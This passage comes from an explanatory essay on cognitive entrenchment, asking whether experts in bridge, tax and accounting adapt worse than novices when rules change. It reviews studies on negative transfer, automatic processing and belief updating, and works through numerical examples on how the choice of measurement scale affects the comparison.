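This fits an argument in *Analogy Expertise and Experience*, an article in the University of Chicago's law review, that analogical reasoning begins with perceiving a similarity, which depends on a person's knowledge, training and experience. If so, practitioners should usually see useful similarities that students miss. But the same training could make a new problem look like the hundreds of routine ones they have handled, which is roughly what Marchant and colleagues think happened to the senior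 practitioners in their study.

Lewis also found that experienced preparers were better than novices at recognising which facts were relevant to a tax issue. Those with more experience of the specific matter seemed to notice for themselves when an important fact was missing. A prompt that something was missing changed the strength of the less experienced preparers' recommendations, but made no significant difference to those of the more experienced.

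Earlier studies that Lewis reviews support the same conclusion. In one, 52 preparers from large accounting firms considered a property tax shelter. The chance of an audit affected the advice of preparers with up to five years' experience, but not the advice of those with more. In another, 67 tax managers judged whether a client should deduct the cost of playing golf. Only the less experienced managers were influenced by whether the client had already paid too much or too little tax during the year, which has no bearing on whether golf is a business expense.

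All these preparers knew the law they were applying, so the results show how much experience helps when the rules don't change. One of Lewis's examples shows how a change could make the same knowledge a handicap. Tom makes a loss on a holiday home that he rents out for 100 days a year. Under the rule Lewis describes, he can't deduct the loss if personal use reaches 14 days or a tenth of the days let, whichever is greater, so his limit is 14 days. Tom, his wife and their child stay for only eight days, but stays by close relatives also count. His parents' seven days and his brother's four bring the total to 19, so he can't deduct the loss.

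An experienced preparer knows to ask about the relatives, but a novice may not think to ask and will then get the answer wrong. Suppose lawmakers change the rule to count only days when Tom, his wife or his child is there. Tom is back to eight days and can deduct the loss. An expert who still counts the other relatives' days will refuse a valid deduction, while a novice who never knew about them will get it right by luck, like the bridge beginner who throws away her lowest card out of habit.

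### When accountants change the method behind a figure

A separate line of research studies how people who use accounts respond when the method for calculating a familiar figure changes. In 1966 Yuji Ijiri, Robert Jaedicke and Kenneth Knight suggested that managers might go on treating a figure as they always had, even though it no longer measured the same thing. This became known as the functional fixation hypothesis, after experiments in which people who knew an object's usual function failed to see that it could serve another, for example that a box full of tacks could also hold up a candle.

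Suppose, for example, that each unit of a product takes £60 of materials and labour, and that its share of the rent and other fixed costs is £20. The accounts show a cost of £80 under full costing and £60 under variable costing, which leaves out the fixed costs. A manager who is used to full costing and adds 25% to the reported figure charges £100. If the accounts switch to variable costing and she still adds 25%, she charges £75, which is less than the full cost. She would have to add two-thirds to reach the old price.

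Robert Ashton tested the hypothesis in 1976 with a task of this sort. Business students priced a series of products from information that included unit cost. Partway through, the method of calculating that cost was switched from one to the other. Ashton used statistical models of each student's prices to estimate how much weight they gave to cost before and after the switch. Many students failed to adjust how they used the cost figure to suit the new method.

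The participants were students, so the experiment can't show whether experience makes the problem worse. Some may have failed to adjust because they didn't understand what the switch meant or didn't know how to correct for it, rather than because of an entrenched habit. Experience might well help with both. A manager who has used full-cost figures for twenty years has had more time to form a habit, but she probably also knows what they include.

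The change is also hard to classify as deep or surface. It looks superficial because the product, its customers and the best price all stay the same. But the new costing method keeps the word "cost" and attaches it to a different quantity, so a manager who glances at a column headed "unit cost" may see no sign that anything has changed. New card faces change only the appearance of the cards, and a bridge player can see at once that the green lanterns are unfamiliar.

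Changes in accounting standards can affect people in both ways at once. Since 2019, an international standard has required companies to record most of their leases on the balance sheet, including many they previously left off. For the accountant preparing the accounts, this is a deep rule change, because the correct entry for the same contract is now different. An investor reading the accounts faces something more like the pricing task, because the company may look more indebted than it did the year before, although it rents the same buildings on the same terms. Experience could plausibly help one and hinder the other, so a study that mixed preparers and investors might find no effect of experience.

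The preparer may also be slow to correct a mistake for reasons that have little to do with her schemas. Davis and Solomon note that colleagues review tax work soon after a preparer completes it, but mainly to check that it is thorough and defensible. The tax agency's verdict, if it ever comes, may arrive up to three years after the client files. A tax adviser who misreads a new statute could therefore repeat the error for several years, even if she is willing to change her mind, whereas a bridge player who misjudges a new rule about the lead finds out on the next trick.

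## Does a larger drop show that experts are less adaptable?

Frensch and Sternberg's bridge experts reportedly had more trouble than novices when a deep rule changed. This doesn't by itself show that the experts were less adaptable, because they knew the old rules well and so had a lot of useful knowledge to lose. Someone with no useful knowledge of a rule can't be hurt by its removal, even if she is very rigid.

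### Experts have more to lose

Suppose experts solve 80% of problems under the old rules and 55% under the new ones, while novices go from 40% to 35%. The experts lose 25 points and the novices only 5. But the experts still lead by 20 points, so an expert is still the better choice for solving the next problem.

Part of that loss would happen even to an expert with no rigidity. Imagine that 40 of every 100 problems depend on the rule that has changed, and that experts used to get 80% of both kinds of problem right. An ideally flexible expert drops her outdated knowledge at once and then does as well on the 40 problems as a novice, who gets 35% right, so she solves 14 of them. She still solves 48 of the other 60, which brings her total to 62, down from 80. She has lost 18 points because some of what she knew is no longer true. Only the other 7 points of the experts' drop need a further explanation,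 such as old habits interfering.

If 60 of the problems depended on the changed rule, the same calculation would give her a score of 53. The real experts scored 55, so their drop could be explained without rigidity. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know both the size of the drop and how much of the experts' knowledge the change had made useless.

For the same reason, a small drop is weak evidence of flexibility. Someone who guesses on a test with four options per question will score about 25% both before and after a rule change, even though she hasn't adapted to anything.

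### How the scale can change the verdict

Suppose the experts fall from 95% to 85% correct and the novices from 50% to 35%. The novices lose more in percentage points, 15 against 10. But the experts' mistakes triple, from 5 to 15 per 100 answers, while the novices' mistakes rise by 30%, from 50 to 65.

Measuring performance in log-odds gives more weight to changes near the top and bottom of the scale. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Experts who are right 95% of the time have odds of 19 to 1, and their log-odds are the natural logarithm of 19, or 2.94. When they drop to 85%, their odds are 5.67 to 1 and their log-odds are 1.73, a loss of 1.21. The novices start with even odds, or log-odds of 0, and fall to −0.62. On this scale, the experts lose about twice as much as the novices.

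| Invented example | Before | After | Points lost | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, experts | 80% | 55% | 25 | 1.19 |
| First example, novices | 40% | 35% | 5 | 0.21 |
| Second example, experts | 95% | 85% | 10 | 1.21 |
| Second example, novices | 50% | 35% | 15 | 0.62 |

In the first example both scales give the same verdict, but in the second they disagree, although nobody's answers have changed.

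Educational testing provides one reason to compare experts and novices in log-odds. In the widely used Rasch model, the log-odds that a person solves a problem equal her skill minus the problem's difficulty. Suppose a rule change makes every problem one unit harder. An expert who used to solve 95% of problems now solves about 87%, and a novice who used to solve 50% now solves about 27%. The novice loses roughly three times as many percentage points, even though the task became harder by the same amount for both.

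Log-odds have drawbacks too. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is a drop of 2.3 units, nearly twice the experts' drop in the second example, although it adds less than one mistake per hundred answers. The better scale depends on the question. A firm that wants to know how many more clients will get bad advice should use percentage points, which reflect the number of mistakes. A psychologist who wants to know how far a change weakened people's grasp of a task needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of skill. Log-odds have that property only if something like Rasch's model fits the task.

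Some comparisons give the same result on any scale that keeps the scores in order. If experts start above novices and end below them, for instance, they have lost more on every such scale. In the tax experiments, the treatments helped the students and harmed the experts, and the directions of those effects would also be the same on any such scale. But the bridge experts stayed ahead of the novices, so the claim that they lost more could depend on how Frensch and Sternberg scored the play.

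The surface changes in the bridge experiment might still support the claim. Bilalić and colleagues write that the novices were "more impaired by perceptual changes". This could mean that new card faces hurt novices more than they hurt experts, or that they hurt novices more than the deep changes did. If the second reading is right, and the experts did worse under the deep changes than with the new faces, then each group found a different change harder, and that pattern would hold on any scale. The first reading compares the size of one group's loss with the other's, so it has the same problem as before.

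### Separating the drop from the recovery

Psychologists who study how people respond to change at work often use the task-change paradigm. Participants practise an unfamiliar task, usually on a computer, and then the experimenter changes how it works without telling them. The experimenter records performance throughout, and so can measure both how far it falls after the change and how quickly it then improves.

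To separate the two, researchers fit a growth model, which describes each person's performance as a line with a break in it. A simple version is:

score = *a* + *b* × (rounds since the start) + *c* × (1 after the change, 0 before it) + *d* × (rounds since the first changed round)

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the rate of learning before the change, *c* is the immediate jump or fall, and *d* is the difference between the rates of learning before and after the change.

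Suppose a trainee scores 40 in her first round and gains four points a round until she reaches 60 in the sixth. The task then changes, and she scores 50, 52 and 54. The model predicts that she would have scored 64 in the seventh round without the change, so *c* is −14. She now gains two points a round instead of four, so *d* is −2.

Her score fell by 10 points from one round to the next, but the model puts her loss at 14 because she was still improving and it predicted a gain of 4. An expert who has scored 80 for years has stopped improving, so the model predicts another 80. If he scores 66 after the change, he has also lost 14 points. Comparing just the last score before the change with the first one after it would put his loss at 14 and hers at 10. This makes the expert look more fragile than the novice because it leaves out the gain she would otherwise have made.

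Lang and Bliese (2009), in *General mental ability and two types of adaptation to unforeseen change*, applied a model of this kind to a complex decision-making task. They call the immediate loss "transition adaptation" and the later relearning "reacquisition adaptation". People with higher general mental ability (roughly what intelligence tests measure) lost more performance immediately after the task changed. Lang and Bliese found no evidence that ability was related to how people relearned the task.

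People with higher cognitive ability tend to learn more from the same practice, so they probably had more to lose when the task changed. Their larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that they adapt badly. Psychologists have long found that cognitive ability goes with better performance in education, work and everyday life, and the larger drop is compatible with that.

One possible explanation for the drop is that attention is limited. A new task takes a lot of attention, and people with higher ability can usually cope with heavier demands. The task takes less attention with practice, but an unexpected change makes it demanding again. Someone who had been performing very well may therefore get much worse and still be better placed than others to deal with the change.

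An earlier experiment found a different pattern. LePine and colleagues (2000), in *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, had 73 undergraduates make decisions on 75 problems in a three-hour computer simulation. The rules that determined the correct decision changed after problems 25 and 50, and nobody told the students. The study measured cognitive ability and two personality traits, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Before the first change, only cognitive ability helped to explain how well the students did. After the changes, the effects of these traits became stronger. If the changes had mainly removed the abler students' advantage, the effect of ability should have become weaker.

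The two experiments used different tasks, which may be enough to explain why their results disagree. Their measures also differed. LePine and colleagues looked at how strongly ability predicted decisions before and after the changes, while Lang and Bliese separated the immediate drop in performance from what came next. Abler people could lose more in the first few decisions and still do better over the following twenty, but only if they recovered more of what they had lost, and Lang and Bliese found no sign of that.

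Later researchers have looked at when the relationship holds. *General Mental Ability and Goal Type as Antecedents of Recurrent Adaptive Task Performance* proposes that it depends on the type of goal people pursue, and that it may shift as they get used to unexpected changes. Walkowiak (2020) examined task consistency in an experiment set in an air traffic control environment. If such conditions matter, one study with one unexpected change can't establish that higher ability is generally a disadvantage.

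The word "adaptive" adds to the confusion because it has more than one meaning. Wheeler (2012), in *Adaptive Performance, Cognitive Ability and the Moderating Effect of Task Characteristics*, describes an adaptive individual as someone with a general tendency to perform well in complex environments that are often unpredictable and ambiguous. By that standard, the experts who fall from 80 to 55 are more adaptive than the novices who fall from 40 to 35, but the novices are more adaptive if the word means a small immediate loss. Both uses are reasonable, but a writer who switches between them can wrongly conclude that experts cope worse when the evidence shows only that they lost more.

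These studies compare people of different general ability who have all recently learned the same task, not people with different years of expertise. Dane attributes entrenchment to experts' very frequent use of their schemas, and a student who has spent an hour or two with a simulation has had little time to become entrenched. A bridge player with twenty years' experience may have average general ability, and a gifted beginner has no old bridge habits to overcome. The studies are useful mainly for their method, which researchers could apply to experts and novices.

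Researchers would have to decide carefully whether to announce the change. Bridge players normally hear about a new rule before they play, and tax advisers usually know that a law has changed. If the change is unannounced, participants first have to notice it, which should be easier for those who were doing well. Someone who is right 95% of the time would get three attempts in a row wrong by chance only about once in 8,000 times, so three straight mistakes strongly suggest that something has changed. For someone who is right half the time, the figure is one in eight. An unannounced change could therefore give experts an advantage that an announced one wouldn't.

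The way researchers choose experts can also exaggerate the drop. If they count whoever scored highest before the change as experts, some of those people will have been lucky, and their scores will tend to fall in the next round even if the task stays the same (regression to the mean). Researchers can account for this by choosing experts on other grounds, such as tournament rank, or by including a comparison group for whom the rules never change.

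### Is bridge with new rules still bridge?

Bilalić and colleagues object that altered bridge is a new game, in which nobody is yet an expert, and measuring the drop perfectly would not answer this objection. The same objection applies to an example from baseball. According to Kilov's *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, major-league players routinely hit balls that travel at over 153 kilometres an hour, but professional hitters failed to hit the pitches of the Olympic softball champion Jenny Finch, which reach about 110. Kilov treats this as evidence that expertise is brittle. But softball has a larger ball, a different field and a different style of pitching, and few people would call the hitters inflexible for failing at a sport they had not practised.

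A skill can also be narrow without doing harm outside its range. In the video game Tetris, players rotate shapes made of four squares to fit them together. Kilov describes a study by Sims and Mayer (2002), who found that highly skilled players were better than less skilled ones at mentally rotating Tetris shapes but not at rotating other shapes. A change that takes experts outside the range of their skill would produce a similar drop, in which they lose their advantage but don't become worse than novices.

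The objection is harder to reconcile with Bilalić and colleagues' definition of flexibility, which is the ability to adapt to problems that require new methods or knowledge, or a modified version of an existing method. A bridge player who faces a new rule about the lead has such a problem. Bilalić and colleagues could reply that they want to know how experts deal with unusual problems inside their own domain. This is a sensible question, but people who worry about entrenchment usually want to know what happens when the domain itself changes.

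Kilov's account of a domain offers an answer to the objection. He defines a domain roughly as all the situations people can reach by following an activity's rules, with an emphasis on those that matter in realistic performance. His example of chess suggests that a domain can stay the same despite some changes to its rules. A chess master doesn't become a beginner when officials change the number of moves after which a player can claim a draw.

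But Kilov also accepts that if the rules change enough, people can stop being experts without any change in their abilities. He thinks this can happen even when the rules stay the same. For example, a player who has built her game around one opening may stop being an expert once someone discovers a good reply and it becomes widely known. On his account, Bilalić and colleagues are therefore partly right, because a large enough change would leave bridge experts without expertise in the altered game.

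Kilov admits that there is some "wiggle room" in how large a rule change is large enough, and chess history suggests why a sharp line would be hard to draw. In the late fifteenth century the queen went from a weak piece, which moved one square diagonally, to the strongest on the board. This altered the value of nearly every plan, yet people still called the game chess. The lowest-card rule in bridge seems to fall between the queen's change and a new rule about draws. It changes who leads to most tricks but leaves the deal, the ranking of the cards and the need to follow suit as they were.

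The new-game objection is weakest when a game counts as new if experts no longer have an advantage in it. No rule change could then show that experts had fallen below novices in their own domain, because the fall itself would prove that the domain was new. That would settle by definition whether experts adapt badly.

If altered bridge is a new game, the experts' lead over novices shows that much of their skill carried over, but it isn't evidence that experts are flexible within bridge. Defenders of experts therefore can't dismiss the larger drop because it occurred in a different game and then cite the experts' higher scores in that game as evidence of flexibility.

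Researchers can test whether knowledge of the old rules helps or hinders under the new ones without settling what to call the altered game. They could compare bridge experts with equally able people who had never played bridge and learned only the altered version. If the experts did better, their old knowledge would still be a net benefit, even after a large drop in their performance. If they did worse, it would be a handicap. Ordinary novices are a less suitable comparison because they have learned some of the old rules too.

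### Waiters and the water level

The conflicting results from waitresses and bartenders on the water-level task show how easily a comparison between experienced and inexperienced people can mislead. The task, which comes from the psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, tests whether people know that still water stays level when its container is tilted, and many adults get it wrong.

Hecht and Proffitt attributed the servers' poor judgements to a way of seeing the problem that helps them carry drinks without spilling, whereas the puzzle required them to imagine a spill. Vasta and colleagues reported the opposite result in 1997, and it would have been just as easy to explain if it had come first. One could have said that people who handle drinks all day have seen more tilted glasses than anyone else, so they know what the water does. When a theory of expertise can explain both a finding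 and its opposite, a neat explanation gives little reason to trust the finding.

Bilalić and colleagues raise the new-game objection here too, since waiters are experts at serving drinks, not at judging angles. A simpler problem is that people choose their jobs, so waiters may differ from the comparison group in age, schooling and many other ways. A single comparison of accuracy can't show whether years of serving drinks made waiters worse at the puzzle or they would have done badly before they started.

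The bridge experiment is less exposed to this problem if Frensch and Sternberg compared each group's play under the altered rules with its own play under the normal ones. But this comparison doesn't remove every difference between the groups. For instance, if the experts were older than the novices, and older people take longer to get used to any new rule, the experts would lose more because of their age rather than their expertise. Testing some older novices would help separate the effects of age and expertise.

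## Why might a rule change hurt those who know more?

If an expert's knowledge were only out of date, she would do as well as a novice on the problems affected by a new rule. In the earlier example of 100 problems, she would still solve 62. If real experts solve only 55, something they learned under the old rules is probably making them worse. Psychologists call it negative transfer when what someone learned on an old task makes them perform worse on a new one.

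A rule change could hurt experts in four ways. Practice might leave them with automatic responses that they can't switch off, or with fast routines that start whenever a familiar cue appears. Their ideas might depend on each other so much that correcting one upsets many others. Or they might have seen the old rule work so often that a few failures don't persuade them it no longer holds. All four could be true of the same person, but they predict different kinds of drop and recovery in performance.

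### Automatic responses

An experiment on spotting letters provides one of the clearest demonstrations that practice can backfire. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, gave four people four consonants to look for on each trial. They then showed 20 frames in a row, each with two characters, for a fifth of a second per frame. For each person, the targets always came from one half of the alphabet and the distractors from the other, so a target on one trial was never a distractor on another.

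At first, people found just over half of the targets and kept repeating the four letters to themselves. After about 600 trials they reported that they had stopped repeating the letters, and after about 900 they were finding 90% of the targets. Shiffrin and Schneider argue that by then a target drew attention without a deliberate search.

After 2,100 trials, the experimenters swapped the targets and distractors and told the participants so. Their performance fell well below its level before any practice. They needed about 2,100 more trials to get back to 90%, more than twice as many as they had needed to learn the original task.

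Shiffrin and Schneider's explanation is that the old targets kept attracting attention after they had become distractors. A person who has spent weeks looking for Bs and must now find a Q still sees the B first, and the Q may have gone by the time she gets to it. A beginner has no reason to check the B first. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. People were much more likely to miss a real target when a former target appeared at the same moment in a position they were supposed to ignore.

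Longer practice seems to make the problem worse. In a further experiment, people who had done roughly 20,000 trials in earlier studies, always looking for digits among consonants or the other way round, had their targets and distractors swapped. They detected both of two targets about 80% of the time before the swap and about 20% afterwards, though they had all predicted that it would make no difference. They hardly improved over the next 1,600 or so trials. They did better once each frame stayed on the screen for twice as long, but their automatic detection had not recovered. The improvement apparently came from searching deliberately for "any number" or "any letter".

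The same people had also practised a version in which a character could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. Replacing the digits in that version with consonants, or the consonants with digits, hardly changed performance. The damage therefore came from reversing roles that had always been fixed, rather than from changing the characters.

If expertise works like this, an expert's performance should drop most where her practice has been most consistent, and telling her about the new rule won't prevent the drop. She could do worse than a novice and would need a lot of new practice to recover. But Shiffrin and Schneider's participants had only a fraction of a second to respond. A bridge player has time to remember the new rule before she plays a card, and a tax adviser can think about a question overnight. The experiment doesn't show that judgements made over minutes or days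 are equally hard to correct.

### Routines that start on old cues

In Anderson's account of skill, a production (a rule that ties a condition to an action) grows stronger each time a person uses it, which makes it more likely to apply again. If its condition still appears after a rule change, the person could take the old action before thinking about the new rule. For example, a bridge player who sees an ace at the head of a long suit may play it to keep the lead, although doing so no longer works.

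Anderson himself did not expect this to do much harm. He argued that a skill carries over to a new task to the extent that the two tasks share productions. If they share none, the old skill neither helps nor hurts. On this view, an expert should at worst fall to a novice's level.

Mark Singley and Anderson tested the idea with the text editor EMACS. One group used it for six days. Another used it for two days, switched for two days to a "perverse" version with the key commands reassigned, and then went back. The command that had erased a letter now moved down a line. The second group was slower than the first on its first day with the perverse version, but most of the difference was gone the next day. Its members were also much faster than they had been as beginners, because they still knew how to plan and carry out an edit. When they returned to normal EMACS, they had fallen no further behind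 the first group, apparently because the perverse version had given them practice in most of the same productions.

Kershaw (2006), in *Negative Transfer in the Learning of Typing Tasks*, found a longer-lasting slowdown. She had 102 students, whose speeds ranged from 12 to 84 words a minute, type word lists for one day on an ordinary keyboard and then for three days on one with R and O swapped, and F and Y swapped. On the first day with the changed keyboard, they took about a second longer than before to type one of the moved letters correctly, and on the third day they still took 0.4 seconds longer. Skilled typists were no slower than unskilled ones at typing the moved letters correctly, but they hit the old key more often.

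The two results may differ because the participants had practised for different lengths of time. Those in the EMACS study had only two days of practice, whereas someone who types 84 words a minute has probably used the same keyboard for years. The baselines also differ, since Kershaw compared people with their own practised typing, while the large benefit in the EMACS study appears in a comparison with complete beginners.

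Whether practice seems to have helped or hurt can depend on the baseline. *Neural correlates of transfer of learning in motor coordination tasks* reports that people who had practised a hand-movement task and then had to do it with its two parts reversed performed worse than a control group. They still did better than they had on the reversed task before any practice.

The strongest evidence against Anderson's view comes from arithmetic puzzles. Woltz, in *Errors in Skilled Performance*, reports a series of experiments that he and Michael Gardner ran for the US Air Force in 1993. In the main task, people reduced a four-digit number to one digit by working from left to right with four rules:

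- Same: two identical digits become that digit, so 77 gives 7.
- Midpoint: two digits that differ by two become the one between them, so 68 gives 7.
- Contiguous: two neighbouring digits become the next in the sequence, so 76 gives 5.
- Last: two digits further apart become the second of them, so 96 gives 6.

In the puzzle 9687, 9 and 6 give 6, then 6 and 8 give 7, and then 7 and 7 give 7. This uses the rules "last", "midpoint" and "same", in that order. The puzzle 9686 starts the same way, but the final step is 7 and 6, which gives 5. Someone who has solved hundreds of puzzles like the first might answer 7 out of habit.

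Woltz and Gardner trained people on half of the possible orders of the rules and then tested them on all of them. In one experiment, a high-skill group had done 1,320 practice puzzles and a low-skill group 360. Participants could retake any puzzle they thought they had got wrong, so the experimenters could tell which errors the participants had not noticed. The high-skill group made unnoticed errors on about 10% of the puzzles with new orders. The rate was between 4% and 6% for the high-skill group on familiar orders and for the low-skill group on both familiar and new orders.

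On new orders, the high-skill group gave unnoticed wrong answers as quickly as right ones, which suggests that they were following the familiar routine. The low-skill group took much longer over their wrong answers than over their right ones, so they had probably lost track while working the puzzle out.

A follow-up experiment by Woltz and Gardner suggests that the high-skill group's fast errors didn't come just from a general habit of answering quickly. Some of the new orders began with the same two rules as a practised order, and others didn't. A general habit of speed should have produced fast errors on both kinds. People made about as many unnoticed errors on each, but the fast ones came on the orders that began with two familiar rules.

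In a simpler version of the task, Air Force recruits got about 20% of the puzzles with new orders wrong after training, compared with 10% at the start. When Woltz and Gardner varied the amount of practice among 667 recruits, those who had practised more made more errors on new orders. People who knew more did worse than beginners, which Anderson's theory of transfer did not predict. But the four rules had not changed, and participants only had to combine them in an order they had not practised. The experiments therefore show that a familiar beginning can trigger the wrong routine, but not how people cope when a rule stops being true.

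Later work suggests that the old routine is more like a chain than a single block that runs to the end once started. In *Representation of memory for order of mental operations in cognitive tasks*, Gardner, Woltz and Bell (2002) found that their results better fitted a chain, in which each step makes the next familiar one come to mind more easily. A person can leave such a chain partway through. They also note that Anderson had by then dropped the idea that sequences of productions fuse into one. Expertise may not fully explain such errors. Gardner, Gyll and Woltz (2000) report that these errors are mainly associated with difficulty in taking attention off familiar operations, and that people prone to them in one skill tend to be prone to them in others.

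The EMACS users may have recovered so quickly partly because they could see their mistakes. Someone who tries to erase a letter and watches the cursor jump down a line knows at once that something is wrong, but someone who answers 7 instead of 5 can't tell from the answer itself that it is wrong.

Routines triggered by old cues should therefore cause errors on particular problems and leave the rest of an expert's skill intact. In the example of 100 problems, suppose the old routine takes over on half of the 40 affected by the new rule and always gives the wrong answer. The expert then gets 7 of the 40 right instead of 14, and her total falls from 62 to 55. How long the errors last should depend on how easily she can notice them.

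### Ideas that depend on each other

The stability that Dane calls entrenchment could come partly from how many links connect the parts of a schema. Phan and Ngu describe experts' schemas as larger, more complex and more interrelated than novices'. This usually helps, because one fact leads to several others. But if one relation changes, everything that depends on it may need to change too.

Suppose a bridge expert has 30 rules of thumb about card play, and 18 of them depend on the winner of each trick leading to the next. A novice has four, and only one depends on this. When the rule about the lead changes, the expert has to reconsider 18 rules of thumb and the novice just one. If the expert corrects only a few of hers, they will contradict the rest. She might remember that an ace no longer keeps the lead, but still save a king to regain the lead later.

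The expert still has 12 sound rules of thumb to the novice's three, so she could easily win more tricks than the novice while she sorts out the other 18. Unlike the typist who hits the old key, she may know exactly what has changed and resist every old impulse, yet still play badly because she hasn't worked out the consequences. Her mistakes should be slow and hesitant rather than fast and confident, and should also turn up in situations that seem to have little to do with the new rule.

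Links between ideas could also make the change easier. If hundreds of formulas in a spreadsheet refer to a single cell for the tax rate, someone can update them all by changing that cell, instead of correcting a figure typed into each formula. Similarly, an expert who remembers why her rules of thumb work can go back to the reason and work forward from the new rule.

Practice may build the same rule into many separate habits. In Anderson's theory, as Woltz describes it, proceduralisation replaces the general variables in a production (an if-then rule for acting) with specific values, which makes it more efficient but less flexible. An expert may then have dozens of quick habits that assume the old rule, and use them without thinking of it. If the rule changed, she would have to discover one by one which habits no longer worked.

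This explanation has weaker experimental support than the previous two, since neither Dane's paper nor Phan and Ngu's reports an experiment. The letter and number experiments used tasks with few connections between ideas, so they can't show what happens when an expert must revise a large, connected body of knowledge. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to compare two rule changes that make the same number of familiar actions wrong but affect different numbers of related ideas. If the linked-schema explanation is right, experts should recover more slowly from the change that affects more ideas.

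### A long record of success

An expert may also be slow to change her mind because she has good evidence for what she believes. Suppose a player has tried an opening lead in 100 hands and it worked in 90. The rules then change so that it always fails. If she judges the lead by averaging all her experience, her estimate of its chance of success after *n* failures is 90 / (100 + *n*), which falls below one half only after 81 failures.

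A newer player has tried the same lead in ten hands, and it has worked in nine. Her estimate of its success rate after *n* more failures is 9 / (10 + *n*), which falls below one half after nine. Both players began by thinking the lead worked 90% of the time, but the expert needs nine times as many failures to give it up.

Averaging makes sense only if the rules never change. Suppose instead that a player allows a 1% chance that the rule has flipped, which puts the odds of a flip at 1 to 99. She expects the lead to work 90% of the time under the old rule and 10% of the time under the new one. A failure is therefore nine times as likely if the rule has flipped, so each failure multiplies the odds of a flip by 9. After two failures the odds are 81 to 99. After three they are 729 to 99, or about 7 to 1, which is enough for her to conclude that the rule has probably changed.

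A beginner may have a much vaguer idea of how often the lead should work. If she expects it to succeed 60% of the time under the old rule and 40% under the new one, a failure is not very surprising in either case. Each failure multiplies the odds by only 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, so she needs 12 failures.

| How the player learns (invented figures) | Failures needed |
|---|---|
| Averages all experience, 9 successes in 10 | 9 |
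| Averages all experience, 90 successes in 100 | 81 |
| Averages all experience, 900 successes in 1,000 | 801 |
| Allows a 1% chance of a flip, expects 90% or 10% success | 3 |
| Allows a 1% chance of a flip, expects 60% or 40% success | 12 |
| Allows a 0.01% chance of a flip, expects 90% or 10% success | 5 |

*For players who average, the table gives the number of failures before the estimated chance of success falls below one half. For the others, it gives the number before a flip is more likely than not.*

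Long experience slows adaptation in players who average their past results, but firm expectations speed it up in players who consider that the rule may have changed. A player who puts the chance of a flip at 1 in 10,000 needs only two more failures to change her mind than one who puts it at 1 in 100. A player who gives a flip no chance at all never changes her mind, since no number of failures can raise a probability of zero.

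A less complete change is harder to detect. If the lead now works half the time, each failure multiplies the odds of a change by 0.5 / 0.1, or 5, but each success multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. If the chance of a change starts at 1%, it is still below 50% after four failures and four successes, but above 50% after five of each. The player in these examples already knows what the new rule would be, but a real expert who notices a change may still have to work out the new rule.

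Research on extinction, in which an action stops being rewarded, suggests that people and animals don't just average their experience. Those who were rewarded every time usually give up sooner than those who were rewarded only some of the time, a result known as the partial reinforcement effect. If they averaged, those rewarded every time would keep going longer. One possible explanation is that a sudden run of failures stands out more after steady success, but psychologists have others. The effect also concerns how regular the rewards were, not how many years someone has spent in a field.

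The allergy-medicine experiment described earlier also fits, because the better-informed consumers' knowledge became an advantage once a cue gave them reason to think something was different. This may be part of why Dane expects entrenchment to depend on a person's task environment. An adviser whose field changes every year, for example, has reason to give a rule change much more than a 1% chance.

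If experts do worse mainly because they have strong past evidence for the old rules, the drop should last until they realise the rules have changed and then shrink quickly, at least if they can tell what the new rules are. Telling them about the change should remove most of the drop. In Shiffrin and Schneider's letter task, people knew about the swap from the start and still did worse than beginners, so doubt about whether the rule had changed can't explain their difficulty.

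### Separating the explanations in bridge and tax

Frensch and Sternberg presumably told their bridge players about the new rules, since players would find it hard to bid or lead correctly under rules they hadn't heard of. If so, strong prior evidence for the old rules is unlikely to have caused the experts' trouble, because they didn't need a run of failures to learn that the rules had changed. The experts might still have kept trusting particular plans that relied on the old rules.

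The surface changes are evidence against another possible cause, automatic responses to the look of the cards. If the experts' advantage had rested mostly on such responses, new faces would have taken much of it away, but Bilalić and colleagues report that perceptual changes impaired the novices more. The experts could still have had automatic responses to something more abstract, such as a long suit headed by an ace, which they could recognise despite the new faces.

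Deep changes might trouble experts more because old cues still trigger their routines, or because their ideas depend on each other. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know which cards the experts misplayed and how long they took. An expert who misplayed an ace immediately was probably following a routine, while one who chose badly after a minute's thought was more likely still working out what the new rule implied. The later accounts of the experiment don't include either detail.

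The tax study points more clearly to old routines, if Marchant and colleagues are right that the treatments reminded the most experienced practitioners of a familiar rule, an explanation they proposed after seeing the results. In the first experiment, practitioners gained as much from reading a relevant case as students did, which is hard to explain if the obstacle was the need to rebuild a large network of ideas.

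The practitioners may also have seen the familiar rule hold in hundreds of cases and so given one court decision little weight. The study can't show whether they were averaging their experience or had considered that the rule might not apply, because distinguishing the two would take a series of problems with feedback after each one.

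## When do experts adapt better than novices?

Dane proposes that entrenchment depends on an expert's task environment and focus of attention as well as on expertise. If so, two people with equal knowledge could cope quite differently with the same new rule, and some experts should adapt better than novices.

### Dane's two conditions

According to Trinh, Dane suggests that experts can stay flexible by working in a part of their field that keeps changing, or by giving more attention to tasks outside the field.

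Consider three tax advisers, each with twenty years' experience. Ann works in an area of tax law that has hardly changed in that time. Beth deals with reliefs that the government rewrites every spring, so she has often had to give up familiar answers and now checks a rule before relying on it. Carl works in the same area as Ann but teaches contract law two days a week. He uses his tax schemas less often, which matters if frequent use makes them stable, and he regularly has to think about problems in other terms. Dane would expect Ann to be the most entrenched.

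Trinh wrote in 2019 that no study had yet tested either idea. The closest evidence comes from workplace surveys of people who have been through a lot of change. *How experts deal with novel situations* (Bohle Carbonell, Stalmeijer and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 21 studies, two of which compared past experience of change with supervisors' ratings of how well people adapted. The correlation was .14 among hotel staff and .16 among military personnel. Squaring these figures shows that experience of change accounts for only 2% to 3% of the differences in ratings. The positive correlations fit Dane's proposal, but the surveys didn't measure how stable anyone's schemas were, and people who cope well with change may choose jobs that involve it.

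Trinh looked at motivation instead, in a survey of 57 employees of an American health services organisation. Whether experts looked rigid or flexible depended heavily on how she measured flexibility. People who rated their own expertise highly also called themselves adaptable. But when they ranked four ways of responding to each of eight situations, such as starting something new, their rankings varied less from one situation to the next than other people's did. Colleagues tended to rate the same people highly on both expertise and adaptability.

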